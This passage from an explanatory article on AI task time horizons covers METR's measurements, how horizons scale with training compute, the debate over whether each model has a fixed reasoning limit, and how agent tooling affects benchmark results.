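To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though somewhat less at the top of the compute range. However, they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Those estimates assume that horizons follow general capability, so the Qwen results can't be evidence that they do.

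A constant relationship between time horizons and compute does not fit the growth since 2024 well. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, while compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. The post attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will be temporary. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so whatever caused the acceleration apparently helped with more than long tasks.

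### Does each model have a fixed reasoning horizon?

Some skeptics expected reasoning models to learn a compact method of reasoning that works for any length of time. They now argue that each model has a fixed limit on how long it can reason, which developers can extend only by scaling up training, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. They expect agents to have the same kind of limit, and each extension to require steeply more compute.

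METR's results partly fit this. The 50% horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to two hours for o3 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so each model handled longer tasks but still had a limit. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has also stayed steady, which suggests that newer models have mostly shifted the whole curve of success rate against task length toward longer tasks. A method that worked at any length should have made the curve flatter.

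Even a model with a general method would have a finite horizon if it made occasional mistakes. On tasks with a fixed procedure, models do seem to have general methods, such as the programs they can write for the Tower of Hanoi. METR's curves can't settle the question, because METR's longer tasks also require new skills.

The prediction about compute has been less accurate. With γ at 0.454 and no better algorithms, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. Because this factor is the same for every doubling, the required compute grows roughly with the square of the horizon rather than exponentially. Better algorithms have made the compute actually needed much lower, and horizons grew faster than compute in 2024 and 2025.

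Tests of 2026 models also suggest that the limit depends partly on the software a model works through. In *ExeWorldBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 got sharply worse at around five stages, but declined more gradually when it worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. In *CEO-Bench*, however, Claude Fable 5 did worse with Claude Code than with a minimal set of tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with OpenAI's Codex, apparently because both models took far fewer actions per simulated day.
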